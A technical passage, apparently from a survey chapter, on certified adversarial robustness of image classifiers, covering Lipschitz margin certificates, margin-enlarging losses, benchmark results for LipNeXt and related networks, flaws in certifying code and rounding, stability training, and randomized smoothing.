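Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, y the predicted class and L the Lipschitz constant of F in L2. A perturbation δ changes the scores by the vector v = F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The lead of class y over another class j then changes by v_y − v_j. This number is the inner product of v with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

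$$|v_y - v_j| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|v\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\| .$$

The lead over every other class starts at the margin M or higher. No class can catch up while √2 L‖δ‖ is below M, so the prediction stays the same whenever

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and top two scores of 2.1 and 1.6, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35 (90/255). The inequality is strict because the two scores can be equal at exactly this distance.

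The factor √2 comes from the smallest change to the score vector that produces a tie, which lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25. The length of this change is √(0.25² + 0.25²), again 0.35. Dividing the margin by L alone would give a radius of 0.5, which is 41% too large. Dividing it by 2L would be safe, but would give a radius of only 0.25.

Brau and colleagues state the theorem for any p-norm, with the divisor

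$$L \cdot 2^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The proof is the same, except that Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. For L-infinity, q is 1 and the divisor is 2L, because the top score can fall by the full amount while the runner-up rises by as much. For the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the divisor is L. The constant L must use the same norm for inputs and scores.

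Treating each pair of classes separately often certifies a larger radius. Suppose the last layer computes the score of class j with the weight vector w_j, and K bounds the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers combined. The score of class y minus the score of class j then has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w_y − w_j‖K. This bound is at most √2 L if L is the product of K and the last layer's spectral norm.

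For example, let K be 1 and let a third class score 1.5. If w_y is 1.0 away from the runner-up's weight vector and 1.3 away from the third class's, the two radii are 0.5/1.0 = 0.50 and 0.6/1.3 = 0.46. The certified radius is the smaller one, 0.46, which comes from the third class. The program therefore has to check every class, not only the runner-up.

These calculations need only the scores from one forward pass. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, which introduced LiResNet, reports certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute.

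L should also include preprocessing. Many image programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the division multiplies any perturbation by 4, and a certified radius that leaves this out is four times too large if read in pixel values.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. The two are equal only if the margin shrinks as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows all the way to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues describe *signed distance classifiers*, two-class models whose score has a gradient of length 1 and, near the boundary, equals the distance to it.

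### Why a large margin alone means nothing

Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 multiplies both L and every margin by 100 but does not change the predictions or the distances to the boundary. A margin therefore gives no information about robustness unless L is known.

Brau and colleagues compared a ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of 146 per unit of distance. The margin of a 1-Lipschitz network can fall by at most 1.41 per unit, so its certified radius of 0.24 requires a margin of 0.34, one thirtieth of the ResNet's. Applying the certified-radius formula to the ResNet and assuming L = 1 would give a radius of 7.2, about a hundred times too large.

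### Losses that enlarge the certified radius

To certify a given radius, a 1-Lipschitz network must have a margin of at least √2 times that radius, which is 0.20 for a radius of 36/255, 0.60 for 108/255 and 1.41 for 1. Brau and colleagues warn that training without regard to the margin can produce correct certificates with radii close to zero. The losses below all reward larger margins but differ in how they treat inputs already certified at the required radius. In these losses, y is the correct class and M is its score minus the highest other score, so M is negative for a misclassified input.

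The *hinge loss* is the simplest:

$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - M\big).$$

The hinge loss falls at a constant rate as the margin grows and is zero once the margin reaches the target, so an input already certified at ε has no influence on training.

*Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a softmax gives to the correct class. Tsuzuku and colleagues adapted it to Lipschitz networks in 2018 by subtracting an offset m from the correct class's score. Prach and Lampert, who developed the AOL layer, later added a temperature t, which divides all scores before the softmax and multiplies the result. With two classes, the loss is

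$$t\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{(m - M)/t}\big),$$

and a typical offset is m = √2 Lε. As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss. At higher temperatures, it keeps enlarging margins that already exceed the target. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. AOL Large fits this pattern. In Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison without generated images, it has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but the lowest accuracy on unaltered images.

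GloRo, the method of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), adds an extra class to the output. Let j be the predicted class and K_ji the Lipschitz constant of its lead over class i. The extra class has the score

$$F_\perp = \max_{i \ne j}\,\big(F_i + \varepsilon K_{ji}\big),$$

which is the highest score a rival could reach, relative to the predicted class, under a perturbation of size ε. If the extra class wins, the prediction has no certificate at ε. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, including the extra one. Because K_ji appears in the loss, the optimiser also learns to reduce the Lipschitz constant, so GloRo needs no orthogonal layers. The loss continues to act on certified inputs, though its effect weakens as the correct score pulls ahead.

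The maximum in this formula selects a single rival class, which can change during training. In the first 100 epochs, the strongest rival differed from the previous epoch for more than 30% of images on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for about 10% on CIFAR-10. Increasing the lead over one class can therefore undo earlier progress against another.

EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), the loss introduced with LiResNet, raises the scores of all rivals at once:

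$$-\log \frac{e^{F_y}}{\sum_i e^{F_i + \varepsilon_i K_{yi}}}, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{F_y - F_i}{K_{yi}} \;\text{ limited to the range from 0 to } \varepsilon .$$

For i = y, the added term is zero. If class i scores higher than the correct class, ε_i is zero and the loss only penalises the mistake. If the correct class leads class i by less than the target requires, EMMA raises class i's score just enough to tie with the correct class. Once the input is certified against class i, ε_i stays at ε and the requirement stops growing.

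If the correct class scores 2.1, its two rivals score 1.6 and 1.5, the radius is 1 and K = √2, a fixed offset would raise the rivals to 3.01 and 2.91. The correct class would then have a softmax probability of 17%. EMMA instead raises both rivals to 2.1, which gives the correct class 33%, and adds more as the network improves. The gradient calculation has to treat ε_i as a constant, because otherwise the added amount would cancel the rival's own score and training would no longer lower it.

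The table shows how strongly each loss enlarges the margin in the two-class case, measured by how much the loss falls per unit of extra margin. It assumes L = 1 and a radius of 36/255, which requires a margin of 0.20.

| Loss | Margin −0.3 (wrong class) | Margin 0.1 (correct, not certified) | Margin 0.5 (certified) | Margin 1.0 (certified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset cross-entropy, t = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
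| Offset cross-entropy, t = 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GloRo | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| EMMA | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The LiResNet paper describes EMMA as shifting the focus to other inputs once an input is certified. With margins this small, the shift is slight, because score differences of a few tenths barely change the output of a softmax at temperature 1. A network trained with GloRo or EMMA can strengthen the shift by learning larger scores if its Lipschitz constant can grow, since larger scores have the same effect as a lower temperature. A network with a fixed constant of 1 needs a suitable temperature or a fixed scaling of its scores.

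BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), uses a *logit annealing* loss that weakens this effect for inputs whose margin is well above the target. According to Brau and colleagues, this keeps the optimiser from using the network's limited capacity on inputs that would be certified anyway. The hinge loss cuts the effect off abruptly at the target, while annealing still builds some margin beyond it.

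The choice between GloRo's loss and EMMA matters more when there are many classes. For the same LiResNet at 36/255, replacing a GloRo loss with EMMA raised certified accuracy from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 difference is only ten test images, too few to support a conclusion.

### LipNeXt and earlier networks

Hu and colleagues used EMMA to train LipNeXt, a network of orthogonal matrices and pixel shifts. LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy in most of their comparisons. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with radii measured in the L2 norm.

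| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
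| Cayley layers | 68 million | Yes | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At about the same size and without generated images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and by 3.4 points at 108/255. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.5 points, so only the lead at the larger radii is clear. Much of LipNeXt's accuracy comes from the shifts. Without them, the 256-million-parameter version certifies only 53.6% at 36/255, because no other step before the final pooling combines information from different positions.

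The 2021 Cayley network trails BRONet by 9.2 points at 36/255. This gap is weak evidence against the Cayley transform, because a later network with Cayley layers comes within 0.6 points of BRONet when both train with generated images. Under these conditions, the seven ways of controlling the layers that Hu and colleagues list all reach certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. Network size, data and training have evidently mattered more than the choice among these layers.

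On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, because the two requirements are so different. They set the largest radius used in training to 1.5 times the test radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Unaltered, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
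| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LiResNet's size in this comparison is uncertain, because the LiResNet paper gives 86 million parameters for the ImageNet model with the same accuracies. There is no Cayley result for ImageNet. According to the same paper, Cayley layers and similar orthogonal convolutions do not easily fit into memory with 224 × 224-pixel images.

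### Gains from size and from generated images

Since 2023, several groups have expanded the training set with images generated by a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. The LiResNet experiments used a diffusion model trained only on the original training images, so the generated images drew on neither outside photographs nor the test set.

Some of the CIFAR-10 results differ only in network size or only in training images, so comparing them separates the two effects. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

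| Change | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters, no generated images | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Generated images added, LipNeXt with 256 million | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| Generated images added, BRONet with 68 million | +5.6 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
| LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million, with generated images | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

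Without extra data, enlarging the network raises accuracy on unaltered images but lowers certified accuracy at the larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to *robust overfitting*, in which a network learns margins around the training images that do not carry over to new images. Generated images help most at these radii. With them, doubling the size of LipNeXt improves every figure, though by less than one percentage point at 72/255 and 108/255.

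Generated images had a smaller effect in earlier experiments with LiResNet. Enlarging the network from 5 to 49 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 64.4% to 66.9%, and adding images from an older type of generator then raised it to 70.1%. A 2025 study by Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

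ImageNet has far more training images, and larger models do better there without generated data. On a subset of 400 classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. At a fixed width of 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and did not improve further with 128.

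Training on generated images can raise certified accuracy almost as much as using a much larger model. It raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 37.6% to 40.7%, half a point below that of a LipNeXt with 23 times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues' claim that LipNeXt leads by 3% at this radius holds against the BRONet trained without generated images. They report no ImageNet results for LipNeXt trained with generated images, so it is unknown whether the gains from generated images and a larger model would add up.

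### Lost accuracy and small radii

Training for a larger certified radius reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters classifies 57.0% of unaltered images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The model trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.4% of images at that radius.

Both radii are small for photographs of this size. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 distance of √150,528 ≈ 388 times that amount. An L2 radius of 36/255 therefore covers a uniform change of only about 0.09/255, less than a tenth of one brightness step, and a radius of 1 covers about 0.66/255, or two thirds of a step. The guarantee covers larger changes per value when they are confined to a few pixels.

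The number of classes also matters. The same LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, trained without generated images, certifies 73.2% on CIFAR-10 and 44.1% on CIFAR-100 at 36/255. The LiResNet paper adds that some ImageNet labels are wrong and that many photographs contain several objects. Requiring a wide margin for one label is hard when another would also be correct. The paper suggests guaranteeing instead that the right label stays among the top few predictions.

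Loose bounds, rather than fragile predictions, may explain some of the shortfall in certified accuracy. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* compared its upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant with lower bounds found by using an optimiser to search for inputs where the network's output changes steeply. The gap suggested that the upper bounds could be tighter, but the search becomes harder in high dimensions, so some of the gap may come from steep inputs that it missed.

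### Errors in the certifying program

The theorem guarantees the radius only if the program uses a valid upper bound on L. Since the radius is the margin divided by √2 L, an estimate of L that is too low by some factor makes the radius too large by the same factor. In the power-iteration example for 32 layers, the program would assume L = 1 when it can only guarantee L ≤ 1.12. For a margin of 0.5, it would report a radius of 0.35, although the theorem guarantees only 0.32.

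Coding mistakes can cause much larger errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in GloRo's reference code that made its certificates false.

One flaw lay in power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 after every round. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, which causes problems only when weights are tiny. If a layer's only weight is 10⁻⁵, multiplying by it twice leaves a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰. Rescaling then gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1, and the vector shrinks further in every round. The code estimated this layer's constant as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

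Tobler and colleagues showed how someone could exploit the flaw to advertise a fragile model as robust. They trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. The product of the two layers' norms stayed the same, but the program now reported very small Lipschitz constants and a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Among the images it certified as robust, attacks within that radius changed the prediction for 8,682. The test set has 10,000 images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

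Another flaw was that the code mishandled ties. When computing the score of the extra class, it should have excluded only the predicted class, but it excluded every class with the same score. If all scores were equal, no other class was left to compare, and the program certified the prediction at any radius even though the margin was zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 models. The last flaw came from limited numerical precision. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant was exactly zero, so the program again certified everything.

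Their replacement bounds the spectral norm from above with Gram iteration, so stopping early can make the certified radius smaller than necessary but never too large. The program uses exact fractions. To keep them manageable, it rescales the matrix in each round, truncates every entry to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the discarded part to the result. Its square-root routine also approaches the answer from above.

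Tobler and colleagues wrote the program in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks mathematical proofs about code. They used the verifier to confirm that a positive answer always implies robustness, assuming a few standard facts of linear algebra. On three dense ReLU networks, the safer bounds barely reduced certified accuracy.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy, verified program | Difference from GloRo's code (points) | Time to bound L |
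|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | −0.01 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | −0.03 | About 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | −0.22 | 19 hours |

Computing the bounds takes a long time but happens only once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. On MNIST, the program certified 95.74% of predictions as robust, whether correct or not, and several attacks left 97.46% unchanged. At most 1.72% of predictions were therefore robust but not certified.

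The verified program handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, which explains its low CIFAR-10 accuracy. Anyone who certifies a convolutional network still has to trust unverified code. They can at least test that code by attacking certified inputs within their stated radii, since one clear success reveals an error in the code or its assumptions.

Verification can also fail because the proof treats the network's calculations as exact, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that exploits this rounding to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. It succeeded even against linear classifiers, for which the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. As a defence, the paper proposes *rounded interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value.

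Low-precision formats make rounding errors much larger. In bfloat16, which LipNeXt uses for training, neighbouring numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and 1/64 apart between 2 and 4. The format stores the scores 2.1 and 1.6 as 2.094 and 1.602, which lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.492. Rounding can also raise the margin, by as much as 0.012 when one score lies in each range. That is 6% of the 0.20 margin required for a radius of 36/255. Earlier layers introduce further rounding errors.

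Rounding the weights also matters, because a rounded orthogonal matrix is no longer exactly orthogonal. If 64 matrices in a row each had a spectral norm of 1.002, the bound on L would be 1.14 instead of 1. Restoring orthogonality after each epoch limits the drift during training, but a certificate should use upper bounds on the norms of the final stored weights, computed in high precision.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) points out that networks with small Lipschitz constants do not magnify rounding errors much. In a 1-Lipschitz network, later layers cannot enlarge an error made in an earlier one, so the total error in the scores is at most the sum of the errors from the individual layers. A certifying program can bound this sum, subtract √2 times the bound from the margin, and then divide by √2 L.

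## Stability training with random noise, and the guarantee that voting adds

Unlike Lipschitz normalisation, which has to control every layer, stability training changes only the loss, so it also works on a network that is already trained. By itself, it does not guarantee that any prediction will stay the same under small perturbations. However, if a network is stable under random noise, it can classify many noisy copies of an input, with each result counted as a vote. The share of votes for the winning class then gives a certified radius.

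### The original procedure

Stability training began as a response to ordinary image processing rather than attacks. Zheng, Song and colleagues showed in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) that a network's output could change sharply between images that look identical. In two neighbouring frames of a video, a classifier scored "fox" at 27% and then at 63%. Compressing a photograph as a JPEG could move its embedding about as far as replacing it with a different photograph.

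Each training step takes a clean image x and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, which gives a noisy copy x′. The network processes both, and the optimiser minimises

$$L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

L₀ is the loss for the original task, computed only on the clean image. D measures the distance between the two outputs, and α is the penalty's weight. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Zheng and colleagues searched σ from 0.01 to 0.4 and α from 0.001 to 1.

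For embeddings, D is the L2 distance. The network produced a vector of 64 features, scaled to length 1, and learned from triplets of a query image, a similar image and a less similar one. The task loss is zero once the query is closer to the similar image than to the less similar one by a fixed margin. Each of the three images gets its own noisy copy.

For class probabilities, the penalty is

$$-\sum_j P_j(x)\,\log P_j(x').$$

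Zheng and colleagues call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their formula is the cross-entropy, which equals that divergence plus the entropy (the uncertainty) of the clean prediction. When the two predictions agree, the divergence is zero, but the cross-entropy is 0.67 if both are 60% to 40% and 0.06 if both are 99% to 1%. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore favours confident predictions as well as stable ones.

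Processing two copies doubles the computation in the forward pass. To save time, Zheng and colleagues first trained the network on the task loss, then added the penalty while fine-tuning only the last fully connected layers. They report that this worked as well as training the whole network with the penalty from the start.

| Task | Test images | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
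| Similar-image ranking (score) | Unaltered | 7,312 | 7,368 |
| | JPEG, quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 |
| | Small thumbnails | 7,160 | 7,172 |
| ImageNet (top-1 accuracy) | Unaltered | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| | JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| | JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

The only large gain is 6.8 points under heavy compression, and the penalty did not reduce accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ranking score is the number of correctly ordered triplets minus the number of wrongly ordered ones. The stabilised ranking network scores 7,172 on thumbnails, below the ordinary network's 7,312 on unaltered images. This contradicts Zheng and colleagues' claim that it beats that score even when its own inputs are distorted.

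They also tested whether the embeddings could recognise near-duplicates, using 650,000 photographs and altered copies of them. With α = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the share of JPEG pairs whose embeddings were less than 0.1 apart rose from 76% to 86%. Moving all embeddings closer together would also raise this share, so the detection results are better evidence, because they also account for different images mistaken for near-duplicates. At the same precision of 98%, the stabilised network found 3.0 percentage points more of the JPEG near-duplicates.

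### Comparison with data augmentation

The usual alternative is data augmentation, which computes the task loss on the noisy copy using the clean image's label. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on the ranking task, the score fell from 7,312 to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and to 5,065 at σ = 0.2. They concluded that the network underfitted, so they kept noisy images out of the task loss.

In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared the two methods more broadly. They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes for 30 epochs without distortions, then continued for 10 epochs with one of the two methods. The distortions included Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, thumbnail resizing, rotation and cropping, each at several strengths.

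With Gaussian noise in both training and testing, the best augmented network beat stability training only near one noise level and did worse elsewhere. With badly chosen settings, augmentation was far worse than no treatment. Mixing clean images back in reduced this damage but also lowered the best result.

The difference was clearest for distortions absent from training. After training on thumbnails, even the best augmented network scored almost 10% below the untreated network on JPEG images, while stability training did no harm. Stability training worked best with Gaussian noise in the penalty for every noise-like test distortion, whereas augmentation worked best when the training and test distortions matched. This is a good reason to prefer stability training when the user doesn't know which distortions to expect.

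This transfer was limited, as training on noise-like distortions brought no noticeable improvement on rotated or cropped images. Laermann and colleagues therefore used such images in the penalty and averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, because neither version of a rotated image is the natural reference. This worked better than the one-sided penalty, although with the worst settings it lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

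Laermann and colleagues picked the best and worst networks by their test performance at one distortion strength, so a user who has to choose settings in advance may do worse than the best curve suggests. The narrow range between the best and worst stability-trained networks is more useful evidence. Stability training also processes twice as many images per epoch as augmentation. Giving augmentation 20 epochs instead of 10 improved its worst network but barely changed its best.

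### The noise penalty and the Jacobian

For small noise δ, a smooth network is almost linear around x:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta,$$

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's derivatives at x. The squared distance between the two outputs is then the sum over all outputs i of (Σⱼ Jᵢⱼδⱼ)². Multiplying out the square gives products δⱼδₖ. These average zero when j and k differ, because the noise values are independent, and σ² when they are equal. The expected penalty is therefore

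$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2 \;\approx\; \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 \;=\; \sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

the noise variance times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Zheng and colleagues use the distance without squaring it, and its average is at most σ‖J‖_F. The Kullback–Leibler divergence behaves similarly for small noise, except that it divides the squared change in each probability by twice that probability.

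The squared Frobenius norm is also the sum of the squared singular values of J, while the worst change depends only on the largest one. A Jacobian with ten nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, gets the same penalty as one with a single nonzero singular value of 3.16, but the largest possible gain is 1 for the first and 3.16 for the second.

A small penalty shows that the network is insensitive in an average direction, but a much shorter change in the worst direction can move the output as far as the noise does. Noise with σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, spread over 3,072 directions. If J has only one non-zero singular value, a chosen change of length 0.1 moves the output as far as this noise typically does. The noise is about 55 times longer than the chosen change, the same ratio as in the linear example.

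The same expansion helps to explain why augmentation behaves differently. For a network with one output F, a target y and a squared-error loss, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, give the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(F(x+\delta)-y\big)^2 \approx (F-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla F\|^2 + \sigma^2 (F-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H ,$$

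where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F and tr H is the sum of its diagonal entries. The stability penalty contributes only the middle term. Augmentation adds the last term, which can be negative, so it can reward strong curvature when the prediction is wrong. The term vanishes when F equals y, and *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) accordingly states the equivalence between noise and a gradient penalty for models that fit their training data.

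A program can compute the Jacobian and penalise its size directly instead of adding noise. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) classes such penalties as Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a measure of a function's roughness to the loss. Rifai and colleagues compared the approaches on MNIST. Input noise reduced the error of a small network from 1.82% to 1.33%, and a direct Jacobian penalty reduced it to 1.31%, a difference of only two digits in a test set of 10,000. Evaluating the Jacobian penalty at noisy inputs also discourages curvature, and this version reached 1.19%. All these errors were measured on unaltered digits, so they show better generalisation but don't measure resistance to attacks.

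The direct penalty usually takes more computation, because a general program needs one backward pass per output to obtain the full Jacobian. Penalising only the input gradient takes a single pass, but training can reduce that penalty without moving the decision boundary. For cross-entropy, the input gradient is Jᵀ(p − e), where J is now the Jacobian of the class scores, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and e is the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%. Doubling both scores leaves the boundary where it was but makes the input gradient about 500 times smaller, because J doubles while p − e shrinks by a factor of about 1,000.

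Making the output flat at the training images also doesn't ensure that it is flat around them. Rifai and colleagues give the example of a narrow spike, whose slope is zero at the tip and enormous next to it. Larger noise covers more of the neighbourhood, but then the linear approximation no longer describes the penalty.

### Collapsed outputs and untested attacks

A network can satisfy the stability penalty completely by giving every input the same output. Only the task loss prevents this, so the weight of the penalty is critical. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, applied stability training to CIFAR-10 at three noise levels and measured accuracy by voting over noisy copies of each image. At σ = 0.25, raising the weight from 2 to 5 reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 10.7%, close to the 10% a network gets by naming the same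 class for every image. At σ = 1, accuracy fell at a lower weight, from 43.5% with a weight of 1 to 17.0% with a weight of 2.

Failure can be harder to notice with embeddings. If their length isn't fixed, multiplying them all by 0.1 reduces every distance by 90% without changing any ranking. Normalised embeddings can still crowd into a small part of the sphere. In both cases, the distance between an image and its noisy copy shrinks, which looks like progress on its own. Comparing it with the distance between unrelated images reveals the problem.

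A network that is stable under noise or compression may also still be vulnerable to attacks. Zheng and colleagues did not test their networks against any attack. Laermann and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method, but they warn that this attack is a poor indicator of general robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) say they do not claim that stability training alone makes a network robust to attacks. Their stability-trained network was vulnerable when they removed the noise at test time.

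### From majority vote to certified radius

Randomised smoothing keeps the noise at test time and lets many noisy copies vote. The network that classifies each copy is the *base classifier*, and the *smoothed classifier* returns the class with the highest probability of winning a vote. Let p_A be this probability and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

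$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. A normally distributed number has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32 (82/255).

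In the proof for two classes, the worst base classifier is the one that loses the most votes for class A when the input moves by δ, among all classifiers that give A a share p_A of the votes at x. It answers B at the points where the ratio of the noise's probability density after the move to its density before is highest. That ratio depends only on a point's position along δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

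Along this direction, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A boundary that leaves a share p_A of the noisy samples on the side of class A therefore lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Class A keeps its majority until the length of δ reaches that distance. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the general formula gives the same radius.

The proof holds for any base classifier, including networks of any size and those with dot-product attention. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote probabilities alone cannot justify a radius larger than the guaranteed one, because some classifier with the same probabilities fails just beyond the guaranteed radius. For a linear two-class classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

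Smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz normalisation. Cohen and colleagues cite later papers showing that Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote probability, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. A change δ can therefore lower the winner's value by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, which gives the radius R again. Because the averaging provides the Lipschitz bound, the network's layers don't need to be constrained.

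The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, which is 43 times the radius in the example. An ordinary network classifies images this noisy badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise augmentation. The underfitting that worried Zheng and colleagues matters less here, since the base classifier never has to classify a clean image.

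The radius is measured on the same scale as the noise, so Jeong and Shin add noise to the original pixel values and make the usual rescaling the first layer of the network.

### Sampling, confidence and cost

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common class as its candidate. It classifies another 100,000 copies, counts the votes for the candidate and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. If this bound exceeds ½, the program uses it as p_A in the formula and sets p_B to 1 minus the bound; otherwise it abstains. The second count needs new copies because the program chose the candidate for doing well on the first 100.

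In the experiments, the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% for each image. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to one class, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius in the example falls only from 0.320 to 0.316. With 90 of 100 votes, the bound is 0.775 and the radius is 0.19. The failure probability applies to each certificate separately, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average.

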